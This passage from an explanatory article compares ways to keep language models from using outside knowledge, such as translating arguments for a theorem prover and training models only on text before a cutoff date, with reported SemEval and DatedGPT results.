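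Kartáč and colleagues built such a system for the SemEval competition using Qwen3 4B and the prover Prover9. The model translated each sentence separately so that it wouldn't see the whole argument at once. On their validation data, the system judged 95.8% of arguments correctly, compared with 84.2% when the model judged them directly. When the model was given the formulas and had to judge the arguments itself, it scored only 79.2%, so it was much better at translating than at judging what followed.

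A stronger model has less to gain from leaving the logic to fixed rules. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All A are B", and then applied fixed rules. The system got every English argument right, but Gemini alone had already scored 98.4%. In the multilingual task with irrelevant premises, the system was 90.6% accurate, partly because Gemini sometimes picked an irrelevant sentence as a premise.

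The drawback of this approach is that a translation error can lead to a wrong verdict even when the prover works correctly. Akinfaderin and Diallo give this valid argument as an example: some fish are penguins, all penguins belong to the class of birds, so some birds are fish. The translating model treated "class of birds" and "birds" as different things, which broke the link between the premises and the conclusion. Their prover evaluated the mistranslated formulas correctly and therefore rejected the argument.

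Such errors mostly affect valid arguments, because a mistake easily breaks a chain of reasoning but rarely creates one. With the prover alone, Akinfaderin and Diallo's system rejected 97.6% of invalid arguments but accepted only 52.2% of valid ones. They got better results by using the prover only when five language-model judges split three to two. The prover overturned 30 of those decisions, 19 of them correctly.

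Outside knowledge can also enter during translation into formulas. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with the premises "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice" and "Any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline". The rewritten premises are that all felines are animals and all cats are animals. These are true, but they aren't the original premises. Both versions of the argument are invalid, so a test that checked only the verdict would miss the change. The example may just be a slip in the paper, but it shows why someone needs to check the formulas against the text.

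A prover also applies the formal reading of the instruction unless the translation adds premises, such as the fact that 1990 came before 1994. Every assumption has to be written down, which makes them all visible but is impractical for most contracts or news articles.

### Removing the knowledge

Forecasters can use a model whose training data predates the outcome, so they don't have to tell it to ignore what happened. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only web pages crawled by the end of that year.

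The models also needed examples of how to follow instructions. People or newer models usually write these, and either could add later knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a newer model turn old web pages into questions and answers, but allowed it to use only words from the page and a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A program discarded any example that broke this rule.

The researchers checked the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicted text from different years. The pattern reversed at the model's cutoff, as expected if the model had learned nothing from after that date. Some influence from the present could remain, because a newer model also chose which pages to turn into examples.

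The researchers then had the models rate news headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, trades based on the ratings had a Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of 3.20. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, including those from years it had already learned about, the ratio rose to 3.65. Some of that increase could come from the 2024 model being slightly better in general, but knowledge of later events probably contributed.

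The main drawback is that these models are weak. Each has only 1.3 billion parameters, and the 2024 version scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge where guessing would give 25%. A forecaster has to choose between a weak model whose training data predates the outcome and a strong one whose answers may reflect the outcome despite the instruction to ignore it. Training a large model for every cutoff date would be very expensive.

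A model that doesn't know a fact may still make up an answer, as the 2024 model did when asked about Claude Code, a product released in 2025. A date limit also can't remove old facts, such as the capital of France, without removing almost everything else. When the forbidden fact is in the prompt, as with game characters, a developer can delete it.

### What each method guarantees

Most of these methods make leaks less likely without ruling them out:

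| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Nothing | Only the prompt |
| Context-aware decoding | The scores stay the same if the text doesn't change them | Access to token scores |
| Turning the knob | Nothing | Access to the model's internal state |
| Training on preferences or paired papers | Nothing | The ability to train the model |
| Translating for a prover | An accepted conclusion follows from the formulas | Text that fits into logic |
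| Date-limited training | The model learned no later events, if the dates are right and no later text slipped in | A new model for each date |

Users of the methods that guarantee nothing have to rely on measured error rates. Those rates may not hold for a different model, a longer text or a question with more steps.

Date-limited training comes closest to the causal definition of a context-only answer, because a model that learned nothing about a later event has no outside knowledge of it that could change its answer. A prover also meets this definition when it judges formulas, but the language model that writes the formulas doesn't.

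A proof from a theorem prover is also a more reliable record of reasoning than a chain of thought. When Prover9 accepts a conclusion, its proof contains the steps that established it. To check whether the answer came from the text, a reader still has to compare the formulas with the original sentences, but the proof shows how the conclusion follows from those formulas.
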